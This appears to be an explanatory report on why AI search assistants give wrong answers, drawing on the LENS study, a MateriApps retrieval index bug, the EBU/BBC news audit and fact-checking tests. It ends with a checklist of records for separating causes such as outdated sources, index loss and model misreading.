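Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a 73% average loss, which is the average share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a 73% drop in performance. The study compares models trained inside and outside the test group, as a test of how much mismatch reduces performance would, but it measures only how often the oracle wins. If the oracle's answer were slightly better every time, the loss rate would be 100%.

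The result for dates is the most relevant to a model that stays in service. The disadvantage was modest and tended to grow as the training data got older. But the oracle was also trained on the earlier months used to train the other model, which probably made the two models more alike.

The results for users and locations are harder to interpret. On a similarity measure where 1 means no difference, user types were slightly more alike (0.61) than time periods (0.54), yet the loss rate for user types was twice as high. The rate also varied little between combinations, so something other than the degree of difference may be causing the loss. Heavy users may often have sent variations of the same template, in which case an oracle could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

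LENS concerns only questions, and none of its models used retrieval, so its results do not show how much unfamiliar documents hurt performance. In a system that retrieves, a question asked in a new way can also make the retriever miss the right documents.

### Installation pages missing from an index

*Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada, 2026) describes this problem in an experimental search assistant for MateriApps, a portal that lists 336 materials-science programs. One step narrowed the search by looking for known catalogue terms in the user's question. It worked almost perfectly on test questions that contained those terms. But when the questions described a research problem in other words, the step never activated in Japanese. In English it activated seven times, always wrongly, and discarded documents that an unrestricted search had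 found.

A more serious failure came from the software that built the index. The portal listed two programs twice, so the crawler collected their documentation under both entries. A cleaning rule then treated any passage that appeared under more than one entry as boilerplate and deleted every copy. For one program, the index lost all 22 installation pages and held only 17 passages, compared with 183 after the software was corrected.

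The benchmark did not reveal the loss because it counted a question about using a program as answered if the search returned any passage about that program, even one from a surviving introductory file. The developers found the problem only when a real user asked how to install a program. The assistant narrowed the search to the right program, but the installation instructions were gone.

The web had not changed, and the language model had not been given an unfamiliar kind of text. The failure could have looked to the user as if the model was unable to read the instructions, but retraining it would not have helped.

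Growth of the index also made retrieval less accurate. When a Japanese version expanded from about 20,000 to 73,000 passages, the share of test questions with a correct result among the first five fell from 100% to 95%. The index used an approximate search that examines only some of the stored passages, and examining more of them raised the share to 99%.

### Audits of AI assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the most detailed large audit of live assistants. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. They evaluated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 for accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether the answers separated opinion from fact and whether they added editorial comment.

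At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, though not all of these answers contained false facts. Sourcing issues were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy issues at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants, mainly because of sourcing. The rate of accuracy issues was similar for all four assistants, between 18% and 22%.

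The method affects these figures too. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which an ordinary user would rarely do. Journalists from the same organisations then graded the answers, including how the assistants had treated their employers' work. They were well placed to notice distortions, but they also had a stake in the results.

The figures also describe products from mid-2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the samples were small and the product versions differed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was still citing the audit in July 2026, and that 10% of people in a large survey used chatbots for news.

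*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported in August 2026 on a test of falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Because the questions contained false claims, the test measured resistance to them rather than accuracy on everyday news.

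*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to testing how chatbots handle changing facts. Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and graded repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Many were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Some also applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country. Asking every day can show when an answer changes, but one different answer doesn't prove an update, because of the same-day variation described above.

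### Why an error rate does not measure distribution shift

The audits report error rates only from live use, so they can't establish the raw drop in performance or the loss caused by the mismatch between training and live use. Their examples also show that similar errors can have different causes.

When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. The article may have been correct when it was published, and Copilot may have repeated it accurately, so at least part of the error was the choice of an outdated source.

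In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope and cited an unrelated Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. The search may have failed, leaving the model to rely on stored knowledge. Copilot made the same mistake but gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer, so it had the relevant fact and failed to use it.

Models can also misread familiar kinds of text. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that a French politician lacked "experience", where the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Models train on a lot of ordinary news prose, so unfamiliarity does not obviously explain this error.

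A chatbot's error rate can rise because it stops declining difficult questions, even if its ability to read search results stays the same. The EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard's finding that chatbots failed to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after adopting live search. NewsGuard saw this as a cause of the increase in false answers.

### Records that would separate the causes

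The operator of a live system can investigate these causes if it keeps enough information about each answer. For a wrong answer, the checks could run in this order:

1. Check the source. The operator needs a dated copy of each page, or at least a checksum, a short code computed from the text that changes when the text does. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses checksums to test whether changed pages explain changed citations. A checksum reveals only that the text changed, so a saved copy is necessary to tell whether the page was wrong.
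2. Check the index. For a private collection, the operator can compare the number of passages from each source before and after cleaning. A fall from 183 passages to 17 would have exposed the missing installation pages.
3. Check the search. *VistaHop* records the search provider, the query, and the rank, address, title, snippet and time of each result, because the provider does not identify the version of its ranking system. *When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends saving the raw search responses so that others can replay them later.
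4. Check the tools. The operator should save the definitions the model received and the replies to its calls, and repeat a few fixed calls regularly. As *ProbeID* found, the version number alone is not enough.
5. Check what the model received. The harness may have shortened or dropped a good search result, so the operator needs the exact text in the context window, along with the versions of the model and system prompt.
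6. Replay that text several times. If the model usually answers correctly, the original error was partly chance. If it keeps failing although the text contains the answer, the problem lies in how the model uses the text.

A model may fail repeatedly on good evidence because the question is hard, so repeated failure doesn't prove distribution shift. The operator can rewrite the evidence in a plainer or more familiar form and try again. Success would show that the form matters, but the new version may also be easier for any model to read. To measure how much the mismatch between training and live use reduces accuracy, an operator with access to the weights would have to train a copy of the model on saved live contexts with checked answers, then compare it with the original on later questions that neither had seen.
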